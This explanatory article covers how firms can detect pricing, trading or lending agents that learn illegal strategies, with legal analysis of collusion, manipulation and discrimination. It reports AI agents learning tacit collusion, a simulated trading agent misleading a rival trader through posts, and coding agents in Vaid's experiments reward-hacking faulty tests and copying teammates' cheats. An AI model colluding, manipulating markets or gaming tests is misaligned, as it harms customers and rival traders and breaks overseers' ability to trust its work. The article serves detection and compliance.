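# How a company could find out that its own optimizing agent has learned an illegal strategy

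## What does it mean for an agent to learn an illegal strategy?

Companies use software to set the prices of hotel rooms and petrol, place orders on exchanges, choose who sees an advertisement and decide who gets a loan. Some of these programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others find their own rules by trial and error. The company sets a goal, usually profit, and the program tries different actions and keeps those that serve the goal. An agent is software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work, whether the company built it or bought it.

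Some profitable strategies are illegal. Two shops earn more if neither undercuts the other, a trader earns more by misleading other traders about the market, and a lender may earn more by turning away a whole group of people. An agent that optimizes for profit can learn any of these strategies even though no one at the company asked for it or would have approved, so the company may be breaking the law without knowing it.

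The use of such agents varies by industry. Automated pricing has been common for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 popular Amazon items had already automated their prices. It is harder to tell how much of this software learns, because firms rarely disclose what they use. Finance has been more cautious. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and about 100 completed the questionnaire. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of the responding firms said they had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within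 a year. These answers were self-reported. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, similarly told a conference of central bankers in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, though she said this could change quickly.

### An agent that learns to price

Suppose an online shop sells umbrellas that cost it $4 each, and its pricing agent may charge $6, $8 or $10. One other shop sells the same umbrella. Every morning the agent reads the rival's latest price and sets its own, and every evening it receives a single number, the day's profit. That number is the reward, which the agent is trained to maximize.

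The simplest agent of this sort keeps a table. There is a row for each price the rival might have charged and a column for each price the agent could charge itself, and each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, that follows from charging that price in that situation. Most mornings the agent takes the column with the highest estimate. Now and then it picks at random, since a price it never tries can teach it nothing. In the evening it corrects the one cell it has used:

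new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate in tomorrow's row)

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far one day's result moves the estimate, and δ, the discount factor, sets how much tomorrow's profit counts next to today's. Suppose the rival charged $10 yesterday, and today the agent charges $10 and sells 30 umbrellas for a profit of $180. If the old estimate was 500, the best estimate in tomorrow's row is 600, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, then the estimate for charging $10 rises to 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × (180 + 540), or 522. This procedure, called Q-learning, is slow because each day updates only one cell. The simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

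When they do settle, the table works as a rule that gives the agent a price to charge in response to each price the rival might charge. That rule is the agent's policy, and training is the process that produced it. If the company saves a copy of the table and switches off the random tries and the corrections, it has a frozen policy, which it can test as long as it likes without changing it.

If the agent charges $8 while the rival charges $10, it sells 50 umbrellas and makes $200 that day, more than the $180 it makes at $10. But the rival also runs an agent, whose policy responds to a cut by charging $6 for three days. The first shop has to match the $6 and makes $70 on each of those days. The four days that begin with a cut therefore bring in $410, compared with $720 for four days at $10. So the agent's estimate for $8 falls, its estimate for $10 rises, and it stays at $10. The rival's agent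 learns the same lesson about cutting its own price. Customers end up paying $10 for an umbrella that would have cost less under competition.

Nobody told either agent to do this. The first agent received a reward of 180, and it would have received the same reward whether the profit came from a popular umbrella or from a truce with the shop next door. Because the reward counts only profit, training does not favour lawful ways of earning it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made this connection for trading in a 2024 speech. According to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he said that an unconstrained profit-maximising function could lead to collusion or destabilising behaviour. To subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the law, someone would first have to measure the breach, and a company that could do that would already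 have found out about the illegal strategy.

Agents that run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can reason in words and act, have no such table. Their policy lies partly in billions of numerical weights and partly in text: the deployer's instructions, the documents the agent reads, and the notes it keeps from earlier sessions. Profit can be the reward in training. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, reports that developers now tune some of these models directly on trading returns. Profit can also be just a goal stated in a sentence of the instructions. Either way, changing the text can change what the agent does without changing any of the weights.

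### Programmed, assisted and unaided

The umbrella sellers have learned to collude. To an economist, firms collude when each keeps its price above the competitive price because the others would retaliate against a cut. High prices without this threat of retaliation are not collusion. The competitive price is the one at which no firm could earn more in the current period by changing only its own price. Collusion is tacit when firms manage it without any agreement or communication.

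Manipulation means trading, or spreading information, to push a price up or down or to give others a false picture of supply and demand. The classic form is spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel. Ren and colleagues describe a less familiar form in a simulation where a trading agent controlled an LLM that posted on a social feed. The agent learned to mislead another trader who followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

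Discrimination means treating people worse because they belong to a protected group, such as a race or a sex, or applying a rule that disadvantages them more than others without good reason. An agent can discriminate without data on race or sex. For example, an agent that buys the cheapest clicks for a job advertisement may show it mostly to men.

Software can take part in such conduct in different ways. Sometimes a person programs the software to do it. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used programs that placed large orders only to cancel them, and an American appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), writing in *Science*, treat that case as a precedent for prohibiting particular algorithms. Sometimes people agree on the conduct among themselves and use software to carry it out, as a group of poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace did with pricing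 algorithms. Calvano and colleagues argue in another article that software that merely helps people collude raises no new antitrust issue. And sometimes an agent finds the conduct on its own, as the umbrella sellers did.

An illegal strategy is hardest for a deployer to detect when the agent discovered it unaided, because the usual traces are missing. Coscia's programs showed what he intended, and people who conspire have to communicate, which leaves messages and witnesses. An agent that has learned to collude leaves no messages, and its code contains a learning procedure and a profit target, both innocent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that collusion or manipulation might emerge in this way without the human manager's intention or awareness, because some models learn while interacting with other models and their outputs are hard to explain. It also warns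 that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely, a possibility with no close human equivalent in everyday compliance work.

Calvano and colleagues identify an offsetting advantage by comparing the evidence that human and algorithmic collusion leave. When employees collude, investigators can discover their communications but can't inspect the pricing rule in their heads. Learning agents may not communicate at all, but their pricing rule is in software, where someone can test it. Prices are visible but hard to interpret in both cases. A company whose agent has learned an illegal strategy on its own is therefore better off in one respect than a company with a crooked sales manager, provided it has access to the agent's policy.

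The distinction between assisted and unaided learning is less clear for LLM agents. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, pricing agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. A manager who writes "protect our margins over the long run" has given the agent some guidance without ordering collusion, and would probably be surprised to learn that the phrase mattered.

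### Agents that break rules no one asked them to break

Most of the evidence that agents in commerce discover illegal strategies unaided comes from simulated markets. A large set of programming experiments provides evidence for the broader claim that agents break rules without being asked to and learn to do so from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. About four fifths of the 20,111 agents in these experiments ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

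Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, the agent was not allowed to tailor its code to the tests and had to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code and failed, or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

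When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of each teammate's code from the previous round, marked accepted or rejected depending on whether it had passed the tests. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated even though the file was still empty. Vaid found that the cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that any code would count as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence resembles what a company would ordinarily write to tell an agent how its success will be measured.

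The cheating then spread to other agents. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In a separate experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% did so even when the file included a note that an audit had since overturned the decision. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and put one cheater in each. Each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

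The habit weakened once agents could no longer see the earlier text. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a fresh problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

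The agents broke no law. They cheated on programming tests, every task had the same kind of flaw, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results don't show how often a pricing or lending agent would break a statute, but they are relevant to how a company should check its agents. The models' weights stayed fixed across conditions, so a check of the same model by itself would have found a cheating rate of 7%, compared with 94% when it had the shared file. An agent can pass its tests before deployment and later learn forbidden conduct from something it reads at work.

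### What a deployer can look at

A company that suspects its agent of learning an illegal strategy has, at best, four kinds of evidence. One, which nearly every company has in some form, is a record of inputs and outcomes: what data the agent received, what it charged, ordered or offered, and what resulted. These records can omit what connects an input to an action. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which a trading agent receives a doctored headline on day 1 and stores the belief that a stock's outlook is positive. It buys the stock on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. The order log shows the purchases, but only a log of the agent's memory would show the stored belief that connected the headline to them. None of the studies they surveyed recorded everything that, by their count, a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision: the time-stamped inputs,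 the reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and any human intervention.

If the threat of a price war works, no one cuts prices and the price war never happens, so a colluding agent's records won't show any retaliation. The umbrella shop's log would show two sellers at $10 week after week, just as it would in a quiet, honest market. With a frozen policy, the company can test what the agent would do in a situation that never arose. It sets the rival's price to $8 and sees whether the agent would retaliate.

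The answer is less definite for an LLM agent, because it can respond differently to the same input. Ren and colleagues report a study that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Frontier models gave the same result in 50 to 96% of cases. Much smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable, but they were right only 20 to 42% of the time. So the company has to ask the agent the same question many times and measure how often it gives each answer. Because of Vaid's results, the company also has to keep the agent's instructions, shared files and stored notes fixed, along with its weights.

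The training history includes the reward formula, the data or simulated market in which the agent learned, and the copies of the agent saved along the way. It can help distinguish between explanations that fit the finished policy equally well. Suppose the umbrella agent refuses to charge $8. Price cuts may have brought retaliation during training, or customers may have hardly noticed a $2 difference, so that the cut simply lost money. The finished table looks much the same in both cases, but the company can tell them apart by checking the log of what followed each cut. An agent that keeps learning after deployment adds to this history every day, and a company that overwrites old versions loses it.

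The last sources of evidence are the model's internals and, for an LLM, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Vaid used both. Agents that copied a cheat often wrote that the approach seemed acceptable based on earlier team records. In a small open model, Vaid used a probe (a detector trained on the model's internal activity) to measure how strongly the agent registered cheating as permitted, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told outright that it could cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, with wide margins of error on both. Vaid gave more weight to the experiments that changed the label and observed the behaviour, because written reasoning can leave out what caused an action. Ren and colleagues also rank the agent's own account lowest. Their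 ranking, which follows how an auditor would judge evidence, rises from that account to the company's internal records, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model, and finally the records of outsiders such as an exchange or a broker.

How much of this a company can reach depends on where the agent came from.

| Evidence | A company that built its agent | A company that rents it from a vendor |
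|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outcomes | Whatever it chose to log, including the steps in between | Its own inputs and the agent's outputs; the steps in between only if the vendor exposes them |
| Frozen policy | Saved copies of any version, to run at will | Queries to the vendor's service, where the version may change |
| Training history | The reward, the data and earlier versions | Usually just the vendor's documentation |
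| Internals and reasoning | Weights, internal activity, full written reasoning | No weights; written reasoning in whatever form the vendor passes on |

Many companies fall between the columns because they write an LLM agent's instructions and keep its memory themselves but rent the underlying model. In the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, 凤凰网 reports. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own assurances. A company that rents a model also can't assume that its agent's policy is frozen, because vendors update hosted models and the configuration it tested may not be the one now running. Even the basic facts a vendor gives about a model can be wrong. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their vendors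 stated.

Collusion depends on both sellers' policies, and building its own agent gives the umbrella shop access to only one of them. The shop's table shows that $10 pays best when the rival charges $10. Whether that amounts to collusion depends partly on how the rival's agent would respond to a price cut, and partly on the price that competition would have produced, which in turn depends on the rival's costs. If the rival pays $9 for each umbrella, $10 is the lowest of the three prices at which it makes any money, so it has no reason to go lower even without a threat of retaliation. The shop cannot see the rival's costs, and asking for them would itself risk breaking competition law. Calvano and colleagues note that even courts do not use the competitive price as a benchmark for collusion, because too many of the quantities behind it are hard to observe or measure.

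The same blind spot exists in lending. Ren and colleagues describe simulated credit markets in which every lending agent passed its own fairness check, but the agents together disadvantaged one group. A lender in such a market could have had every record, saved copy and weight of its own agent, and the agent would still have passed.

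## When is a strategy illegal if no one intended it?

The facts that determine whether a company has broken the law through its agent vary with the kind of conduct. Price collusion requires an agreement between competitors. Market manipulation usually requires intent in the United States, while in the European Union a misleading effect can be enough. A decision can be discriminatory because of the reason for it or because of its effect on a group, though US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rules about effects. A company would therefore miss some violations if it looked only for bad intentions, and would flag lawful conduct if it looked only for harm.

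### Collusion requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated older phrases for such an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement between competitors to fix prices can be a crime, and it is illegal per se, which means that a court condemns it without weighing its effects on the market.

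High prices alone do not prove an agreement. In a market with few sellers, each one knows that the others will see a price cut and match it, so all of them may keep prices high without communicating. An economist would call this collusion if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, but American courts treat it as independent conduct, which is lawful. One practical reason is that a judge can order competitors to stop talking to each other but can hardly order a shop to ignore what its rival charges.

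The two umbrella shops are in this position. Their agents saw only public prices, and no one at either shop made an agreement with the other or even knows about the truce. The shops have probably not violated section 1, but the law is unsettled. The first two federal appeals rulings on algorithmic pricing both concerned hotels that used the same vendor's software, so neither settled what happens when separate agents learn to collude on their own.

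A plaintiff can prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence, but must show both parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together, and what courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit recognizes at least three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the company's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances passed between competitors. In a market with few sellers, the first two may be weak evidence, because sellers who merely watch each other also profit from high prices and avoid cutting them. The umbrella agents would produce parallel prices, a motive and an apparent refusal to compete, but no assurances. The price data would look suspicious, but the shops would have a good defence.

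European law is slightly broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but stop short of an agreement. The Court of Justice allows a firm to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, but prohibits direct or indirect contact that removes their uncertainty about each other's plans. Tacit collusion between independent agents without such contact is therefore mostly lawful in Europe as well.

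Even slight indirect contact can be enough for a concerted practice. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%, then built the cap into the software. The Court held that national judges could presume that an agency took part if it knew of the message and did not distance itself, for example by objecting to the message or reporting it. Sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm as it would be for an employee under its control. Under that principle, a company could hardly avoid liability for a concerted practice by blaming its software, but liability would still require a concerted practice.

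This matters for LLM agents, which can write to other companies' agents. If one proposed a price floor to a rival's agent and the rival's agent accepted, the two would have made contact and perhaps exchanged assurances without any person taking part. The Commission's comparison with an employee suggests that the companies could be liable. American law also holds companies responsible for what employees do in their jobs, but it is an open question whether a court would extend that to software.

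### How a shared pricing tool can create an agreement

Suppose both umbrella shops rent their agents from one vendor and send it their daily sales and stock levels. The vendor's model can then use the second shop's stock level when it recommends a price to the first. American lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and the shops as the spokes. It is a price-fixing conspiracy only if it also has a rim, meaning an agreement among the shops. Without a rim, the vendor just has a separate contract with each shop, and a court would normally weigh the benefits of those contracts against their harms.

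The Atlantic City hotel case depended on whether the competing hotels had agreed with one another. Guests sued a group of casino-hotels and Cendyn, whose Rainmaker software recommends room rates. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private prices and occupancy, and that the software used all the hotels' data to recommend a rate to each. The hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time. They could refuse, but Cendyn allegedly reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them.

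The guests also argued that the prices made no sense for competing casinos. A casino-hotel earns most of its money from gambling, so when rooms are empty it has a strong reason to cut rates to bring in gamblers. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

A district judge dismissed the complaint because it did not show an agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. The judges relied heavily on allegations that each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on its rivals' current private data, that the rivals knew this too, and that they would not undercut it. The hotels replied that they kept the final say over prices, but the judges cited an old rule that competitors fix a price when they agree on it,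 whether or not they always charge it.

The hotels had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, and the district judge took this as a sign that they had not acted together. The appeals judges thought the dates might be irrelevant, because a tool that adapts to new data could become a means of collusion years after a company bought it. A legal review at the time of purchase would not catch a strategy that the tool learned later without anyone planning it.

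The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the defendants, asked the judges whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in Excel. The judges said no, because the stations would not be pooling confidential data or relying on each other not to undercut prices. They borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission: if a person is not allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

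The ruling has limited force because the judges had to assume that the guests' allegations were true. They made no finding about how Rainmaker works and noted that the guests will face a higher burden later. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, ruled the other way in another case over Cendyn's software, upholding the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the new ruling as a break from that one, and A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* points to the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important difference. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because by the time of their appeal the Las Vegas plaintiffs no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another and challenged only the hotels' licences with Cendyn.

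### RealPage and the use of rivals' data

The American government's main case of this kind is against RealPage, the largest seller of rent-setting software in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to use its software in ways that aligned their rents. The statement also describes built-in rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The case did not go to trial, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) includes no admission of wrongdoing.

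The settlement sets separate rules for running the software and for training it. When the software calculates a rent, it may generally use only public information and the landlord's own private data. When RealPage trains the models behind it, it may use other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The existing models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on how far the software moves a rent must apply equally to increases and decreases.

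A rented pricing agent may receive no rival's data on the day it sets a price and still have learned from such data in training, so a clean record of its daily inputs would not rule out the use of rivals' data. The Justice Department wrote that the terms of the rental-housing settlement reflect the facts of that market, where most leases last a year, so other industries can't treat them as safe limits. Year-old data would be much less useful to a cartel in a market where prices change hourly, but it might still be current in one with ten-year contracts.

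Customers can face legal claims as well as vendors. In a September filing about Pinnacle, a landlord that used the software, the Justice Department (2026) alleged that Pinnacle and other users understood that the software was likely to align their prices. A company that rents an agent therefore needs to know what its staff were told about the agent, as well as what data the agent uses.

### Where prosecutors look for intent

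Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, placed intent in "the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system" in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said that what matters is what a person knew and did with that knowledge, whoever wrote the code. He applied the same reasoning to language models. Many AI providers by default train on what users type, so if competitors give the same model confidential data and know that the others do too, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy.

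Glad also reminded companies that price fixing is a crime of general intent. The government has to prove that people meant to do what they did, but not that they knew it was illegal, so approval from a company lawyer is no defence.

This covers the executive who knowingly uses software to do what would be illegal in person. It does not obviously cover the umbrella shop's manager, who never meant to cooperate with the shop next door and does not know that the agent does. The case is harder if the manager finds out and leaves the agent running. Glad said he was not announcing a legal theory, and he spoke before the Third Circuit ruled. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September he pointed out that the hotel ruling came at an early stage of a private civil case, while prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

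### State laws on pricing algorithms

Several states have amended their antitrust laws to cover pricing algorithms. California's law is the broadest because it applies to every industry. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more parties, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The data need not be confidential, so a rented agent that reads rivals' public prices could meet the definition.

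Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself, but it becomes illegal in California when it is part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another party into adopting a recommended price. The coercion rule requires no agreement among competitors, so a vendor could break it by punishing customers who override its software. The statute also makes it easier for plaintiffs to reach the stage where they can demand documents, because their complaint need not rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently.

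None of this applies to the original umbrella shops, which each have their own agent. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* notes that the statute does not appear to cover an algorithm that only one company uses, though other antitrust law still applies.

Other states have concentrated on rents. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies to landlords who follow recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". The law requires that the landlord act "knowingly or with reckless disregard", as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). A landlord who ignores obvious signs of where the recommendations come from may be liable even without knowing for certain. Connecticut also has a law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). New Jersey will become the fourth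 state to expressly regulate rent algorithms when its law takes effect in July 2027, according to DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026).

### Proposals to ban the algorithm itself

Because the law depends on agreement, it leaves a gap when agents independently learn to collude. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed closing this gap by prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties. He argued that courts look for communication because they cannot observe the pricing strategies that cause the harm. Since a software agent's strategy can be tested, the law could prohibit the strategy directly.

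Harrington suggested three steps for deciding what to prohibit. Researchers would let learning agents compete in simulated markets until some groups arrived at high prices and others at competitive ones. They would then compare the learned policies and look for properties that appear only in the policies that produced high prices. Finally, they would rerun the markets with those properties forbidden, to see whether prices fall and whether the ban causes other harm.

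The umbrella agent shows how hard it is to choose which property to prohibit. A rule against cutting prices after a rival does would stop its price wars, but it would also prohibit honest shops from matching a competitor's sale. A narrower rule could forbid cuts deeper than the agent's short-term profit would justify, but applying it would require knowing how customers respond to prices, which even the shop doesn't know for certain.

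In 2022 Alexander MacKay, an economist, and Samuel Weinstein, a lawyer, proposed rules such as limiting how often a pricing algorithm may change its prices or barring it from responding to rivals' prices. Inspectors could enforce such rules without working out what an agent had learned. The drawback is that a shop barred from responding to its rivals' prices couldn't respond by undercutting them. A ban on learned punishment, meanwhile, would miss some harm. Work by Zach Brown and MacKay shows that algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level simply because one seller can reprice faster than another, even when no algorithm has learned to punish.

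A strict ban could also be unfair, because a company may have no way to foresee what its agent will learn and would be penalized for an accident. The best reply is that the company can test the agent, and at present has little legal reason to. But this reply depends on the tests being accurate. If they often flag agents that don't collude, companies will avoid useful software, and if they often pass agents that do, a certificate of good conduct will protect firms whose agents collude. Neither section 1 of the Sherman Act nor Article 101 of the TFEU contains such a ban today.

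### Manipulation can depend on intent or on effect

Suppose a trading agent holds 10 futures contracts and wants to sell them at $100.02, while the best buyer offers $100.00. It places orders to buy 500 contracts at $99.99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand, and one of them pays $100.02. The agent then cancels its buy orders. It has earned a little more than it would have without them. After enough trials, an agent rewarded for profit may do this regularly.

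In American futures markets, this is spoofing if the trader placed the buy orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepted. Congress wrote that definition into the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces it, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough. What the trader intended when placing the orders matters because honest traders also cancel constantly. A firm that offers to buy and sell all day withdraws its orders whenever the price moves, and it commits no offence as long as it was willing to trade when it placed them.

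At the trial of futures trader Michael Coscia, the jury could hear from the programmer who built the software to his specifications. If an agent discovers spoofing by trial and error, there is no such witness. The agent might place large orders only in situations where it then cancels them, which comes close to the behaviour in the definition of spoofing. But prosecutors charge people and companies, so they would still have to show that someone intended this. They would probably look at the people who trained or supervised the agent, or who saw the pattern and let it continue.

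A company can break CFTC rules even if no one there meant to mislead the market. The CFTC's general rule against deceptive schemes covers recklessness, and the firms it registers must supervise their trading diligently.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effects. Under Article 12, manipulation includes an order or trade that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that fixes the price at an artificial level. The article expressly includes algorithmic orders and cancellations that have these effects. A trader has a defence if they can show that they had a legitimate reason for the order and that it followed a market practice the regulator accepts. Regulators can impose administrative penalties without proving that the trader meant to deceive, but the directive that requires EU countries to make serious manipulation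 a crime is limited to intentional conduct.

An American firm investigating the 500 buy orders would therefore need to find out why they were placed and what its people knew, while a European firm would first need to find out how they affected other traders' view of the market. Another standard applies to spreading false information, as the agent described earlier did when it learned to mislead another trader through social-media posts. The European regulation covers someone who knew or ought to have known that the information was false. A company that lets an agent post publicly without checking the posts could find it hard to argue that it couldn't have been expected to know they were false.

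### Discrimination by reason and by effect

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a protected characteristic such as race or sex is a reason for the decision, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment requires intent only in the sense that the company must have acted on the characteristic; it need not have been hostile to anyone. If a lending agent receives applicants' sex as an input and charges women more because of it, the company's good intentions will not help much.

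A disparate impact claim can succeed without proof of what the lender or its agent intended. Suppose a lending agent learns to favour applicants who have lived at one address for three years, and as a result approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. In a typical case, the challenger first shows that the address rule causes the gap. The lender then has to show that the rule serves a real business need, such as predicting default. Even if the lender shows this, the challenger can win by pointing to another rule that would serve the need with a smaller gap.

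Disparate treatment is harder to distinguish from disparate impact when an agent has no data on race but infers something close to it from names, postcodes and shopping habits. Its behavior resembles disparate treatment if its decisions follow race because race itself predicts profit. It resembles disparate impact if the decisions follow income and income differs by race, though the approval rates could be identical in both cases.

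When an agent discriminates without anyone's knowledge, disparate impact is the more natural charge, but American federal agencies have been abandoning it. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to eliminate it from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change. The extent of the change and its importance vary by field.

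The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, no longer recognizes liability for disparate impact, where a lending policy has discriminatory effects that no one intended. Its rules had included an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed that test when it took effect on July 21, 2026, but disparate treatment remains illegal. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* quotes the Bureau's reasoning that the "statutory language does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The Bureau had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

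An agency's reading of a statute does not bind the courts, though, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with this one. Borrowers can also sue for up to five years after a violation, and the next administration could change the rule back in that time. A lender that now stops measuring the effects of its decisions may later have to defend them without knowing what those effects were.

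The law on housing is less settled. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations, and a later HUD notice still described that rule as a proposal. The department had already begun to prioritize intentional discrimination and had withdrawn guidance, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. But the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims (Georgetown Law, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*), and HUD can't overturn that decision by repealing its own regulations. The Act also covers home financing, so mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact suits under it whatever happens to the CFPB's rule.

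The law is firmest in employment, but federal enforcement there has declined. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main statute on job discrimination, in 1991. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. An agent that shows a job advertisement mostly to men is now less likely to attract a federal investigation, but the law on its effects has not changed, and workers can still take disparate impact claims to court themselves.

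States can still enforce their own laws, and both California and New Jersey recognize disparate impact under state law. The California Civil Rights Department opposed HUD's plan in its *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026). Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to a lending model. In July 2025, its attorney general obtained a $2.5 million settlement from Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included harm to Black and Hispanic applicants from the company's automated underwriting.

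EU law calls the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is illegal if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The company's intent doesn't matter. This protection covers race and sex in employment and in access to goods and services, including loans. The EU-wide rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation mainly concern work. Individual countries often go further. A company that lends in Boston and Berlin therefore has to examine its agent's effects on different groups, even if it expects no inquiry from US federal regulators.

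| Conduct | Legal element | Fact the company would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents keep prices high | An agreement (US), or an agreement or concerted practice (EU) | Whether staff, vendors or the agents themselves had contact with competitors about prices |
| Competitors use a shared pricing tool | An understanding that the tool will coordinate their prices | Whether rivals' confidential data enters training or daily use, and what staff knew about it |
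| A party pushes others to follow a common algorithm's prices (California) | Coercion to adopt a recommended price | Whether users face penalties or obstacles when they override it |
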